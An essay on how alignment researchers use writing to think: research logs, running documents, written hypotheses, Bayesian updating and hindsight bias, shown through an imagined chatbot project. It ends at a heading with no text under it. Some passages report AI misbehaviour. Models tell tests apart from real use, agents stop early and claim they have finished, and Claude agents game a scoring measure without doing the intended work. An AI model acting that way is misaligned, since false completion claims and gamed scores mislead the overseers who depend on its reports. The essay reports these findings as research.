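# Writing as a thinking tool in alignment research

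## What alignment researchers write and why it may help them think

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. Alignment researchers write far more than they publish. They keep logs of experiments, list hypotheses, draft arguments, and add to shared documents for months. Much of this is writing to think, done to find out what the writer believes or has missed, whether or not anyone else ever reads it.

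### Empirical and conceptual research

Empirical research draws its results from experiments on AI models. For example, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that language models distinguish a test from ordinary use. They gave six models prompts from standard tests and prompts from real users, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In every model, a simple linear formula applied to the activations could separate the two kinds of prompt better than chance. But when another AI model checked the written answers for any hint that the model being studied had noticed a test, it found none in at least 93.9% of them.

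Conceptual research produces arguments, definitions, proofs or scenarios. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) examines a plan to hand much of alignment research to AI agents, which are AI models that do multi-step work, such as running experiments, with little human input. It argues that the agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them tried to sabotage anything, because alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

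The boundaries around and within alignment research are blurry. *Defining alignment research* gives the example of training a model on human feedback, which counts as both alignment research and ordinary AI development because it makes the model more obedient and more capable. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates empirical from conceptual work by how people check the results. On this view, proofs belong with experiments because mathematics has strong methods of checking, and conceptual research is whatever people can evaluate only by "just thinking about it".

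### One project in four stages

Neel Nanda researches interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and has supervised more than 20 papers. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. An imagined project shows where each kind of writing might be used. The highlights document, written hypotheses and write-up come from Nanda's scheme, and this report adds the other texts.

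Suppose three researchers suspect a chatbot is more careful in safety tests than with customers. During ideation, when they choose a problem, they start a running document, which is a shared document they will add to throughout the project. In it they write down their question, what others have found, and what is still open.

The aim of exploration is just to gain information. Nanda thinks that junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. Our three researchers reword test questions and read a few hundred answers. As they work, each keeps a research log, a dated record of what they tried, why, what they expected and what happened. According to one entry, the chatbot refused to explain lock-picking when the question had multiple-choice options, but explained it when the question had a typo. The researcher also adds this result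 to a "highlights doc", which Nanda recommends because it makes connections between results easier to spot.

Understanding begins once the researchers have hypotheses "you can write down", with some idea of what evidence would count for or against them. The team lists two rival hypotheses. The chatbot may refuse test prompts more often because they look like tests, or because they ask for worse things than customers do. Seeing the two side by side, the team realizes that its evidence so far fits both, and that it needs to send the same request in the style of a test and in the style of a customer. One member wants to drop a planned study of the model's activations and spend the remaining computing budget on this comparison. That member writes a memo, a self-contained internal text that argues for a view or a decision and invites written replies.

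Distillation starts when the researchers are fairly convinced of their findings. They compress these into a few claims and build a case for each that would persuade a sceptic. While drafting the argument, with every claim next to the reasons for it, the team finds a gap. Customers' conversations run to many turns, the tests consist of single questions, and nobody has checked whether length makes the difference. So they return to experiments, which Nanda regards as normal, before finishing the write-up, which presents the results to readers who did not do the work.

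If they had run out of time, they might have posted a research note instead, a short public write-up of partial, negative or unpolished results. The evaluation company Apollo Research did this with its early observations of test awareness in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and warned readers that the analysis fell below its standard for a paper. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) praises the warning but points out that it does not stop others from citing such results as if they were firmer.

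Researchers and engineers claim that this writing exposes confusion, extends memory, and coordinates people. These claims have yet to be tested, and the evidence for them is mostly testimony. Nanda acknowledges this, calling it "a common anecdote" that people did not really understand their project until they wrote it up.

### Exposing confusion

Writing should turn a half-formed belief into either a sentence that somebody could check or a question that the writer cannot answer. This is because, as Matuschak writes in *Writing forces sharper understanding*, it is hard to summarise something you do not sharply understand.

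Take a sentence that our imagined team might well have put in its running document:

> The model knows when it is in a test.

The sentence doesn't specify what the model does that shows this, and there are at least four possibilities. The model might sort tests from real conversations when asked, have different activations in the two, bring up the possibility of a test unprompted, or behave differently.

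*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. It showed 12 models finished transcripts of both kinds and followed each with up to five yes-or-no questions about where it came from. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Depending on the model, a random test transcript outscored a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time (counting ties as half), where guessing would give 50%. The paper deliberately left out whether models think about tests unprompted or act on the thought. Heidari and colleagues compared two other possible measures of test awareness, models' activations and their unprompted mentions of tests, and found almost no relation between them from one prompt to the next, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. This is partly because 94% of answers contained no mention,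 which limits how strongly mentions can correlate with activations. Still, for four of the six models, the activation measure tracked mentions no better than a random direction in activation space would have.

So a repaired sentence, with a figure from Li and colleagues, might be:

When asked whether finished transcripts came from tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random test transcript more likely to be a test than a random real one about 89% of the time. The experiment did not measure whether the model brings up testing unprompted or acts differently in tests.

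It is longer and duller, but a colleague can now disagree with it. Readers can also see that they need to ask which yes-or-no questions the experimenters used. The choice matters, since Li and colleagues found that questions selected because they work well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

One could reasonably object that writing doesn't deserve all the credit for a repair like this, because writing a claim down lets people question it but someone still has to do so. Summerfield and colleagues criticise *Language models often know when they are being evaluated*, which relied on the same kind of sorting evidence. They compare its title to a claim that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones. The word "know" had remained in the title through drafting, revision and release.

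The slogan for this benefit comes from Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who won the 2013 Turing Award for work on systems of cooperating computers. The popular wording is "If you're thinking without writing, you only think you're thinking." In Quanta Magazine's *How to Write Software With Mathematical Perfection* (2022), the interviewer recites that line, and Lamport moves on to software checking without correcting it. *Thinking for Programmers* (Tsai, 2014) quotes a talk in which Lamport told programmers that thinking without writing is "fooling yourself". In an interview with developing.dev, Lamport said that until you write down a belief, "you only think you know it".

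Lamport's own published version is milder. In *Who Builds a House Without Drawing Blueprints?*, an essay on planning software in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that if we have not explained something in writing, we do not know whether we really understand it. He also credited the cartoonist Guindon with an older joke that "writing is nature's way of letting you know how sloppy your thinking is."

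In his published sentence, Lamport claims only that without writing we lack a check on our understanding. That is much easier to believe than the slogan, and it is the claim worth testing. According to the slogan, unwritten thought is not thought. This is plainly false, since people work things out in pictures, in conversation and on walks. The essayist Paul Graham (2022) defends something close to the slogan, that a person who never writes has no fully formed ideas about anything nontrivial, but he has to allow for chess players who play in their heads and for paragraphs composed in bed.

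Lamport also explains how the check works, at least for proofs. In the developing.dev interview, he described a format in which the writer breaks a proof into small steps and names the earlier facts each step depends on. This is more work than an ordinary proof because it exposes steps that the writer had skipped as obvious. A seminar of about twenty mathematicians got angry when he showed it to them. He does not recommend such care everywhere. His essay exempts programs that people write to learn something and then throw away, which describes much of the code in the exploration stage, and he does not promise that planning in writing saves time.

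### Extending memory

Writing can serve as memory for the next five minutes or the next five years. In the short term, people write down what they can't hold in mind at once, such as intermediate results and open questions, so that they can keep working with it. People often cite the physicist Richard Feynman, who reportedly said that his notes were his thinking, not just a record of it.

The source is the *Interview of Richard Feynman by Charles Weiner* (4 February 1973), published by the American Institute of Physics. Weiner, looking through Feynman's notebooks, called them a record of the day-to-day work. Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. When Weiner suggested that the work had happened in his head, Feynman answered that the notebook was not really a record: "it's working". The popular version has "thinking" instead of "working" but keeps the sense of the exchange.

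One episode from Feynman's notebooks shows what he meant. In the summer of 1965 he wanted to learn the physics of the strong nuclear force, and a student had told him that its biggest problem concerned collisions at very high energy. Theory required protons and antiprotons to behave alike there, but in the data they seemed to behave differently. On 5 June he wrote out the problem, a set of questions to himself and a list of things to do. He then summarised the known data and plotted them in a new way, and the points fell on straight lines that could meet where the theory required. By 8 June he had decided that there was no problem. His notes held plots and algebra as well as prose, so the episode supports working on a page in general more than writing sentences. Matuschak, in *Many eminent thinkers need a writing surface to think*, guesses that the page extends working memory, the small amount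 a person can keep in mind at once.

In the longer term, a written record of reasons and dates helps answer someone who later asks why a decision was made. The engineer Brooker (2022) admits to not always remembering the justification for the previous week's decisions, and uses old documents to check whether the reasoning still holds. Feynman began his interview with Weiner by saying he couldn't remember anything, and he needed his notebooks in the same way. But he had put the wrong year on some pages, and he said his conference notes had never been much use.

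### Coordinating people

In a running document, one person states a view and the reasons for it, which should bring out a specific disagreement and then lead to a decision. In the imagined project, one researcher may take "test awareness" to mean that the chatbot mentions tests, while another takes it to mean a pattern in the chatbot's activations. They could agree in meetings for weeks without noticing the difference. A written definition gives them something specific to disagree about before they build two incompatible experiments.

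Brooker makes the boldest claim for this benefit. He estimates that he has wasted at least ten times as much time in conversations that went in circles as in writing documents that proved worthless. This is one engineer's recollection, and it compares only wasted time. It leaves out the time he spent writing useful documents and the time colleagues spent reading them, and Brooker grants that writing well takes a lot of time.

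### Why unclear ideas last in alignment research

In most engineering, testing soon exposes an unclear idea. In some work, which Carlsmith calls "number-go-up", the researcher changes the system and sees whether a score improves. Ordinary science is slower, but a hypothesis still has to fit the data. Parts of alignment research have neither kind of check. For example, no quick experiment can settle whether an AI system that behaves well under supervision would still behave well once it had the power to escape supervision. A confused answer can persist in people's thinking and papers for years. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress on such questions than it has in science.

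Experiments alone do not fix this if nobody has said what they would show. Summerfield and colleagues describe attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The researchers had data and great enthusiasm, but they had not defined what would count as language, and they noted down the most impressive signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who began as a believer, set out to document every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. When he played back the videos, he found that the trainers were unwittingly cueing the signs. He also stated a mundane explanation that others had not, that the animals produced signs more or less at random until food arrived. Funding collapsed after he published. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on whether AI models scheme, that is, covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend.

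That history is fair evidence for keeping complete records and stating hypotheses explicitly. It is weaker evidence for writing on its own, because Terrace also had videotape and statistics to correct him. Similarly, Lamport could run a formal plan through software that searches for errors, and Feynman had measurements to plot. Nanda's advice is for empirical science with short feedback loops, and he says only that it might apply beyond that. A researcher drafting a conceptual argument about future AI systems often has only the draft and a few colleagues to help catch errors. If Bowkis et al. are right about how human judgement fails on such tasks, the researcher and those colleagues may miss the same mistake.

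## Keeping a research log

Researchers need a log most when experiments are slow, because the results may arrive long after they have forgotten why they ran the experiment. Matthew Rahtz learned this while reproducing an early alignment experiment as a side project, as he describes in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the original experiment. The researchers trained programs to play simple games without showing them the score. A person watched pairs of short clips of a program playing and picked the better one in each pair. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from these choices to estimate how good any moment of play was, and the program learned to play in ways that earned high estimates.

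Rahtz expected to need three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but he took about eight. A single training run could last ten hours, and he spent about $850 on cloud computing. Most of the work was debugging. Getting the system to work in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

### A bug that took two months to find

After Rahtz had a first version, training kept failing, and it took him a couple of months to find out why. Images of the game went to both the game-playing program and the reward predictor, and he had forgotten to normalise them for the predictor. Normalising means shifting and scaling numbers to a standard size before they reach a network. The predictor's accuracy, which was the obvious thing to measure, had looked fine.

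Rahtz found the clue when he fed in the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and training improved a lot. He couldn't see why the change should matter so much in the very simple environment he was using, though it was tempting to keep it and carry on. Subtracting one frame from the next turns everything that hasn't moved into zeros, which removes the background. If that helped so much, the background had probably been harming training, which normalisation should have prevented.

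Rahtz says he found the bug almost by accident, and he doesn't credit his log with it. His lesson is to recognise the feeling of confusion and always follow it up. Still, a log makes following up easier. Some of his debugging meant comparing results and thoughts from days or weeks apart, and few people remember a small oddity for that long.

### The four parts of Rahtz's log

In ordinary programming, feedback comes within seconds or minutes, so it is often quicker to try the first idea that comes to mind than to think about it. Rahtz brought that habit to ten-hour runs. He would guess at the cause, start a run, find another failure the next morning and guess again, and a week could go by like this. He became much more productive when he switched to "experimenting a little and thinking a lot", and he says that a more detailed log made the switch possible. The log had four parts:

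- the specific output he was working on
- thinking out loud, such as hypotheses about the current problem and ideas for what to do next
- runs in progress, each with a short reminder of the question it should answer
- results of finished runs, sorted by type of run

He doesn't reproduce a page of it. But one day in the imagined chatbot project might look like this in his format:

| Part of the log | Entries for one Tuesday |
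| --- | --- |
| Current output | Chart of how often the chatbot refuses the same 100 requests in test style and in customer style. |
| Thinking out loud | 9:40. Yesterday I got 31 refusals in test style and 12 in customer style. Bigger gap than I expected. Could be the style. But I also made the customer versions friendlier, so maybe they just sound less harmful. Get someone else to rate them blind. <br>14:10. Read all 31 test-style refusals. Nine of them are just the letter "B". Those are answers! I think my script counts any very short reply as a refusal. |
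| Runs in progress | Run 12, started 11:00, should finish about 17:00. Same requests without the multiple-choice options. Question: do the options alone cause refusals? |
| Results by type | Test style, run 11: 31 refusals out of 100. DON'T USE, see 14:10, probably 22. <br>Customer style, run 11: 12 out of 100. |

The gap of 19 refusals has shrunk to about 10. The researcher noticed because they had recorded some surprise in the 9:40 entry, which gave them a reason to read the replies. Without the warning in the last row, a colleague might put the number 31 in a slide three weeks later. When run 12 finishes, the question it was meant to answer will already be in the log, so nobody will have to work out the run's purpose from a file name.

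### Five minutes before a run

Rahtz also found that some failures were obvious as soon as he saw them, before he had investigated. To catch these earlier, he would stop for a good five minutes before starting a run and ask himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If the answer was "not very", he imagined that it had failed, asked himself what might have gone wrong, and fixed whatever came to mind. He repeated this until a failure would have surprised him as much as possible.

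Before run 12, for example, the chatbot researcher might realise that deleting the multiple-choice options leaves behind the sentence "Choose one of the following." The chatbot would then be responding to a broken question, and the researcher would learn little about the options from six hours of computing.

This exercise catches mistakes in how a run is set up but doesn't test whether the run is worth doing. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, January 2025) lists questions for that: what motivates the experiment, whether something else has higher priority, what result the researcher expects, whether learning it would be useful, and whether too many things are changing at once. Some researchers go further and put a probability on each possible result. But even a one-line expectation is useful in a log, because without it the researcher at 9:40 could easily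 have decided that a gap of 19 was about what everyone had predicted.

### How much one person's experience can show

All of this is one person's account of one project, with nothing to compare it with. When Rahtz began detailed logging, he also began thinking for longer before each run, and towards the end he started recording more measurements and predicting failures. Any of these changes, or months of practice, could explain why the work went better. The log had a significant overhead, and he offers its benefit to his thinking only as an impression.

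He thinks the project made him a much better machine learning engineer but not much better at research, which had been his real aim. He thinks the harder part of research is coming up with ideas that are both interesting and tractable. He suspects he should have worked on this by reading influential papers and writing summaries and critiques of them. His case for logging therefore applies mostly to debugging, where there is a definite fault to find.

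### Logs that begin with results

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Ethan Perez of Anthropic describes a lighter way to keep a log. He often just starts a document when experiments begin running, then adds plots and statistics as results arrive, with his observations and takeaways beside them. He keeps the document as his own record, uses it in weekly meetings and sends it to other people. If it is too detailed for them, he may make a cleaner version, but he advises against spending long on it.

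Hughes and Perez describe how teams keep a research log in a shared table. Each experiment has a row listing its name, tags, the people involved, the date of the last update and whether it is finished. The row opens into a page where the team dumps figures and thoughts as it works. These pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them. The team returns to them when preparing slides for a mentor and when starting to write the paper.

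Rahtz's log is mostly thoughts and Perez's document is mostly results, partly because they disagree about how to do research. Rahtz wants fewer runs and more thinking, while Perez wants as many experiments as possible. Perez says that trying lots of things often matters more than being clever or knowledgeable, since the fifth or twentieth idea on a list may be the first that works.

I don't think either has to be wrong.

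Rahtz was looking for one hidden fault in one system, and he learned little from another run unless he had worked out what to look for. Perez is usually searching among many ideas, where a quick failure rules one out. A log for finding a fault needs to include the reasoning, because the researcher has to fit the same few clues together, but a log for searching among ideas can have just a line or two on each attempt, as long as it includes every one.

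### How much to write and when to summarise

The length of the experiments is a reasonable guide to how detailed a log should be. Rahtz thinks that working without a log is fine when each step of progress takes less than a few hours. Replying to Hughes and Perez, Nanda pointed out that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds. Writing a paragraph before each of those would take up most of the day, so it makes more sense to write one entry for a batch of twenty, with a separate note for anything odd. Whether a fuller log is worth the effort depends on how much time or compute a forgotten or repeated run would waste.

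*Logging Research*, a blog post by a researcher who keeps a daily log, describes a routine that takes very little effort. Each day has a page with sections for what to do next, what was done and random ideas. Unfinished tasks move to the next day's page, and noting a finished one takes less than ten seconds. The researcher reviews the log every week to find habits worth keeping or dropping.

A weekly review is also a good time to ask a question from *How I Think About My Research Process*: "am I getting enough information per unit time?" Researchers tend to overestimate their progress when they rely on memory, and they can correct this by checking the log, where they may find five dated pages about the same broken script.

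The researcher who kept the daily log also had GPT-4 summarise a week of random ideas. The result was a page of headings and praise for the "broad range of innovative thoughts", which the researcher called vague. Newer models would surely write a better summary, but a researcher who reads only the summary misses the chance to notice that, say, Tuesday's puzzle and Friday's result have the same cause. It seems safer to reread the week's notes first and then use the model to look for omissions.

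### What automatic tracking can replace

Software can do some of this work better than people. FloydHub, a cloud service that Rahtz used, automatically saved the code, the exact command, the printed output and the data from every run. Doing this by hand takes great discipline. A researcher who starts three runs, changes one line of code and starts a fourth may be unable to tell a month later which version produced which result.

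The archive was useful near the end of the project, when Rahtz was having trouble with his simplest task, training a dot to move to the centre of a square. He went back to the archived job that had originally worked and ran three more copies. Only one of the three succeeded, so the settings he had trusted had worked the first time partly by luck.

Hughes and Perez recommend a way to keep a research log that needs no special service. They put the scripts for each experiment in a dated folder, number them in the order they ran, and save the identifier of the exact code version. They also track experiments with a program called Weights & Biases, although one commenter on their guide would drop it as soon as it became mildly annoying and save the results to local files instead.

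None of these tools records why someone started a run. *A Research Notebook Your Coding Agent Can Use* makes this point about experiment trackers, which handle measurements and settings well but leave out the reasons a project also needs. A tracker could show that the chatbot team ran the customer-style prompts four times on Wednesday, but not that the first three runs used prompts a colleague had already rejected as too friendly.

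### How logs fail

Recording something does not help if nobody acts on it. Rahtz could see that the number of frames his program processed each second was slowly falling, but he ignored it and so missed a bug for several months.

Another common mistake is to log only the successes. Suppose the chatbot team rewords a test in 20 ways, and each rewording has an independent 5% chance of seeming to matter by luck. The chance that at least one seems to matter is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the log contains only that one, a reader will mistake it for a discovery, because they can't see that one success in 20 is roughly what chance would produce. The ape-language researchers who noted down only the most impressive signs had the same problem. An automatic tracker helps because it records every run, including failures the researcher might leave out.

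Public logs give a sense of how much ordinary failure published papers leave out. *Thomas Kwa's research journal* consists of an introduction and seven dated entries, posted between 12 November and 5 December 2023. Kwa thought junior safety researchers got poor feedback and were probably repeating one another's mistakes, and hoped readers would comment or compare their own methods.

One project tried to make KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, choose the worst move available, in order to learn how it plans. Early results looked promising, but Kwa suspected that the network was doing something trivial. After about 14 days of work, Kwa plotted the moves and found that KataGo was just playing in one of two corners. According to the log entry, this check should have come sooner.

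A few weeks later, Kwa was testing a method for finding circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. The correct circuit in the test model had 11 connections, but the method scored almost perfectly with only two. Kwa spent much of a week looking for a bug and writing more and more tests, but there was no bug. The scoring test replaced values in the left-out parts of the model with values from other inputs, and those values were the same for every valid input, so the replacement changed nothing.

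The journal let other people see both delays, though it prevented neither, and a collaborator used it to ask what had happened to a third project that had dropped out of the entries. But a public log is tempting to polish. Tekofsky's *Research Journals* presents weekly notes from six months of learning about AI safety. The index lists seven posts, and most of the titles, such as "A Simple Alignment Typology", sound more like short essays on ideas than records of what happened that week.

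### Logs kept by AI agents

AI agents depend on written notes even more than people do. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long projects run over many sessions, each of which "begins with no memory of what came before", according to an Anthropic explanation quoted by VentureBeat. A guide from Anthropic uses a research agent to illustrate several ways to handle this. The agent can clear out bulky material that it could fetch again, compact a long conversation, or keep what is in effect a research log by saving notes that later sessions can read.

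*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) shows what such a log might contain. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, asked Claude to write a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang and agrees with an established program, CLASS, to within 0.1%. Claude worked for several days and kept a progress file, which Mishra-Sharma compares to lab notes. He suggests that a good one might include the current status, finished tasks, accuracy tables, known limitations, and failed approaches with the reasons they failed.

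He stresses recording failures, because without that record later sessions will repeat them. In his sample entry, the agent says it abandoned one method of solving equations because the system is "too stiff" for it, and names the method it used instead. Including the reason is worthwhile because, if the equations change in a later session, the agent can check whether the objection still applies.

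The program eventually agreed with CLASS to within 1% across its various outputs, though it was not acceptably accurate in every situation. But for a while Claude tested it at only one setting of the physical parameters. An accuracy table from that period could have been entirely correct and still made a reader far too confident in the program. Agents also sometimes stop early and report that they have finished. To counter this, Mishra-Sharma uses a loop that sends the agent back to work with a prompt asking whether it is really done.

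In alignment research, even an honest log can show steady progress that isn't there if the measure of success is flawed. Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. It gave each agent a slightly different and deliberately vague starting point so that they wouldn't all pursue nearly the same idea. The agents shared findings on a forum and stored copies of their code, and Anthropic kept these records where the agents could not accidentally delete them. But the agents found ways to score well without doing the intended work, and limiting how often they could submit solutions did not eliminate the problem.

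So a reviewer has to check more than the clarity of the notes. They can compare the log with the automatic record of runs, since a log with 12 entries for 40 runs has left something out. They should also read some of the raw outputs, find out which cases the tests cover, and rerun the main result from a clean start. Rerunning matters especially for notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, says that agents are far more effective at experiments when they can use a notebook directly. But Hughes and Perez warn that people can run the pieces of a notebook out of order, which causes bugs. A notebook may therefore display a number that its code would not produce if run from top to bottom.

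Harvard Physics' *Links* describes a particle physics calculation that physicist Matt Schwartz ran with Claude over 270 sessions, using a tree of text files to keep track of the work. A reviewer can't check everything in a project that size, and the obvious place to start is with the results that later work depends on. *A Research Notebook Your Coding Agent Can Use* suggests a layout that makes this kind of review easier. In it, the researcher and the agents share one file per experiment and one per finding, and a one-page summary points to the evidence without copying it.

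Rahtz's log helped him partly because he had to put his own guesses into words, which someone reading an agent's log doesn't have to do. Mishra-Sharma did learn a surprising amount of physics from the agent's record of changes to the code, but he learned it by looking up whatever he didn't recognise, which took more effort than skimming a report that everything was going well.

### Recording research to train AI models

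Logs might also be useful to future AI models. *Logging Research* raises the possibility of training a model on past logs to predict what a researcher should do next, but describes this as "a bit far-fetched". A more detailed proposal is for alignment researchers to save the edit histories of their documents and code, and perhaps record their meetings, screens, keystrokes and spoken thoughts.

The argument is that a ten-page paper may rest on years of thought that it doesn't record, so a model trained only on papers gets the conclusions without most of the steps. With an edit history, it could practise predicting the next change to a half-finished draft, or learn how a writer responds to a colleague's objection. The proposal is also meant to give alignment research a head start, since other fields would not have similar data.

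Saving edit histories takes almost no effort, whereas Nanda estimated that narrating his work aloud would make it take 10–20% longer. Recordings could also leak private conversations or research that is dangerous to publish. The case for collecting records of human research is probably weaker now that agents can run alignment experiments and leave detailed records of their own. Human records may still be valuable for the parts of research that agents do badly, such as deciding which problem is worth months of work.

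Recording could also change what people write. Rahtz ended up trying to log everything that went through his head, which must have included many bad guesses. A researcher who expects an employer to store the log and a model to learn from it may leave out the bad guesses, which are a large part of what a finished paper doesn't show.

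## Writing down hypotheses and predictions before a result is known

A one-line prediction in a log is enough to help a researcher notice a surprising result. When an experiment is expensive, or when several explanations compete, it can be worth writing more. Researchers list every explanation they can think of, including dull ones such as a bug, and note what each predicts for the experiments they could run next. They choose the experiment for which those predictions differ most and record a probability for each result. Then they run it and update their confidence in each explanation.

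### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses and Platt's notebook

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin worried that researchers who have one good idea grow fond of it, with what he called "parental affection". Without meaning to, they dwell on the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't, until the theory seems overwhelmingly established. Calling it a working hypothesis doesn't help much, since people can grow just as fond of a hypothesis. He recommended considering every reasonable explanation from the start, so that the researcher has less reason to favour one.

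Chamberlin's example was the basins of the Great Lakes. Some geologists credited old river valleys, some credited glaciers, and others thought the earth's crust had sagged. He thought all three had contributed and that the real problem was to work out how much each had done. A geologist with only the glacier hypothesis would have found good evidence for glaciers and not looked for other causes.

Chamberlin did not tell anyone to write down their family of hypotheses. He thought reasoning with several hypotheses at once was "impossible of verbal expression", because words can follow only one line of thought at a time, and he expected people who practised it to become rather silent. His objection is fair for prose, but a table or branching diagram avoids much of the problem by showing several explanations side by side.

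The advice to write hypotheses down comes from the biophysicist John Platt. In *Strong Inference* (1964), he turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine: think of alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat with the hypotheses that remain. He described the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner, molecular biologists in Cambridge. The top line held the newest result, the next lines held two or three explanations or a list of "what he did wrong", and the lines below held experiments that could shorten the list. Colleagues came in during the day and argued about what was on the board. Platt recommended spending half an hour to an hour every day writing out this kind of tree of explanations and experiments in a permanent notebook.

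Platt credited this method with the rapid progress of molecular biology and high-energy physics. But he chose two fields that were already doing well. In *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) object that he never showed that successful sciences use the method more often than others. Platt also acknowledged that expensive experiments had led physicists to plan carefully. His paper is therefore poor evidence that the method works, although it describes the method well.

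### Why did refusals fall?

Suppose the imagined team trains its chatbot to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. After training, the chatbot refuses fewer of them. The team hopes the training caused the drop, but the script that counts refusals may have a bug, or someone may have changed the prompt format between the two tests. The team gives these three explanations probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

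The team could repeat the test with new harmless questions, but all three explanations predict another drop, so the result would teach the team almost nothing. It could instead use a control set of dangerous requests, which the chatbot should still refuse. If the training works as intended, refusals on this set should hold steady, so the team gives a drop a probability of only 0.1. If the cause is a counting bug, the probability is 0.8, because the bug would probably affect both sets. If the cause is a new prompt format, the probability is 0.5, because refusals could go either way. The team chooses the control set and writes these numbers down.

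Refusals fall on the control set too. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each explanation:

P(explanation | result) = P(explanation) × P(result | explanation) ÷ P(result)

Here P(result) is the sum of the products in the fourth column of this table.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of a drop on the control set | Product | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training works | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
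| The script has a bug | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| The prompt format changed | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Sum | 1 | | 0.39 | 1 (apart from rounding) |

The team should now look for a bug. If refusals on the control set had held steady, the same calculation would have raised the probability that the training works from 0.5 to about 0.74, so the experiment was worth running whatever the result.

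An ordinary significance test would miss most of this. It checks whether a drop this large would be likely if nothing had changed, but under all three explanations something did change. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects his method to the debate over whether to use such tests or model selection, in which researchers compare several models on the same data.

The inputs are guesses, and a colleague might reasonably dispute the 0.1, because training a chatbot to refuse less could easily make it refuse less across the board. With 0.4 in that cell, the bug ends at 0.44 and "the training works" at 0.37, which is close to a tie. The disagreement is about whether "works" covers training that also weakens refusals of dangerous requests. It is much better to have that argument before the result is known, when nobody can tell which definition will make the project look good.

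The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation on the list is true. But several could be true at once, such as a real improvement and a bug that exaggerates it, or the true explanation could be missing from the list. Adding a row for "something else" helps a little if an explanation is missing. If the team gives that row a prior probability of 0.2, scales the other priors down to make room, and gives it a 50% chance of producing the drop, the bug's final probability is 0.47 instead of 0.62.

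### Remembering what one expected

If the team kept all this in its head, hindsight bias would make its memory of the numbers unreliable. People who have learned how something turned out tend to believe they had expected it.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this on students in Israel. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visit, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to mark which outcomes they thought had happened.

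About three-quarters of the students mostly recalled higher probabilities than they had given for events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after about two weeks and 84% after three to six months, which is an ordinary length for a research project. The effect was much weaker for events they thought had not happened, with 57% mostly recalling lower probabilities than they had given.

The distortion could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the typical recalled figures. On those lines, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it had not.

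Later evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. In another experiment, Fischhoff (1975) had people read about a historical or clinical event with four possible outcomes, told some of them which outcome was true, and asked everyone how likely each had been. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and failures in 2024 and 2025. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* covers a study closer to a researcher's situation, about surprise at the results of experiments. It lists one replication, which it counts as a success, with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40.

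Nobody can say how badly a given alignment researcher will misremember what they predicted. But writing down a numerical prediction with the date takes a few seconds, and the researcher can then check it instead of relying on memory.

### Hypotheses that arrive after the result

Readers of a paper can't consult the researchers' memories to find out when a hypothesis was formed. In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the title word for "hypothesising after the results are known", which he defined as presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. His survey data suggested that at least some forms of HARKing were common, even though many people thought them inappropriate.

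Suppose most of the drop in the chatbot's refusals was on chemistry questions. The team could write that it had expected this because chemistry questions contain many alarming words. But if the test covered ten subjects, one was bound to show the largest drop, and the team would probably have found a reason for any of the ten. A reader who thinks the team named chemistry in advance will be too impressed. The team can avoid this by saying that the idea came from the data, or by testing the idea on new chemistry questions.

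Philosophers dispute how much harm the practice does. *The Costs of HARKing* argues that the twelve harms Kerr proposed are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence or ignore the checks that peer review and public data provide. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* identifies when the practice makes findings less reliable and when it makes them more reliable. An explanation is no worse because someone thought of it late. But the reader of the chemistry result needs to know how many other explanations the team would have accepted, and a dated list is an easy way to show this.

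Preregistration makes the list public. Researchers post their hypotheses, and often their planned analysis, before they see the results.

### Predictions about a maze-solving network

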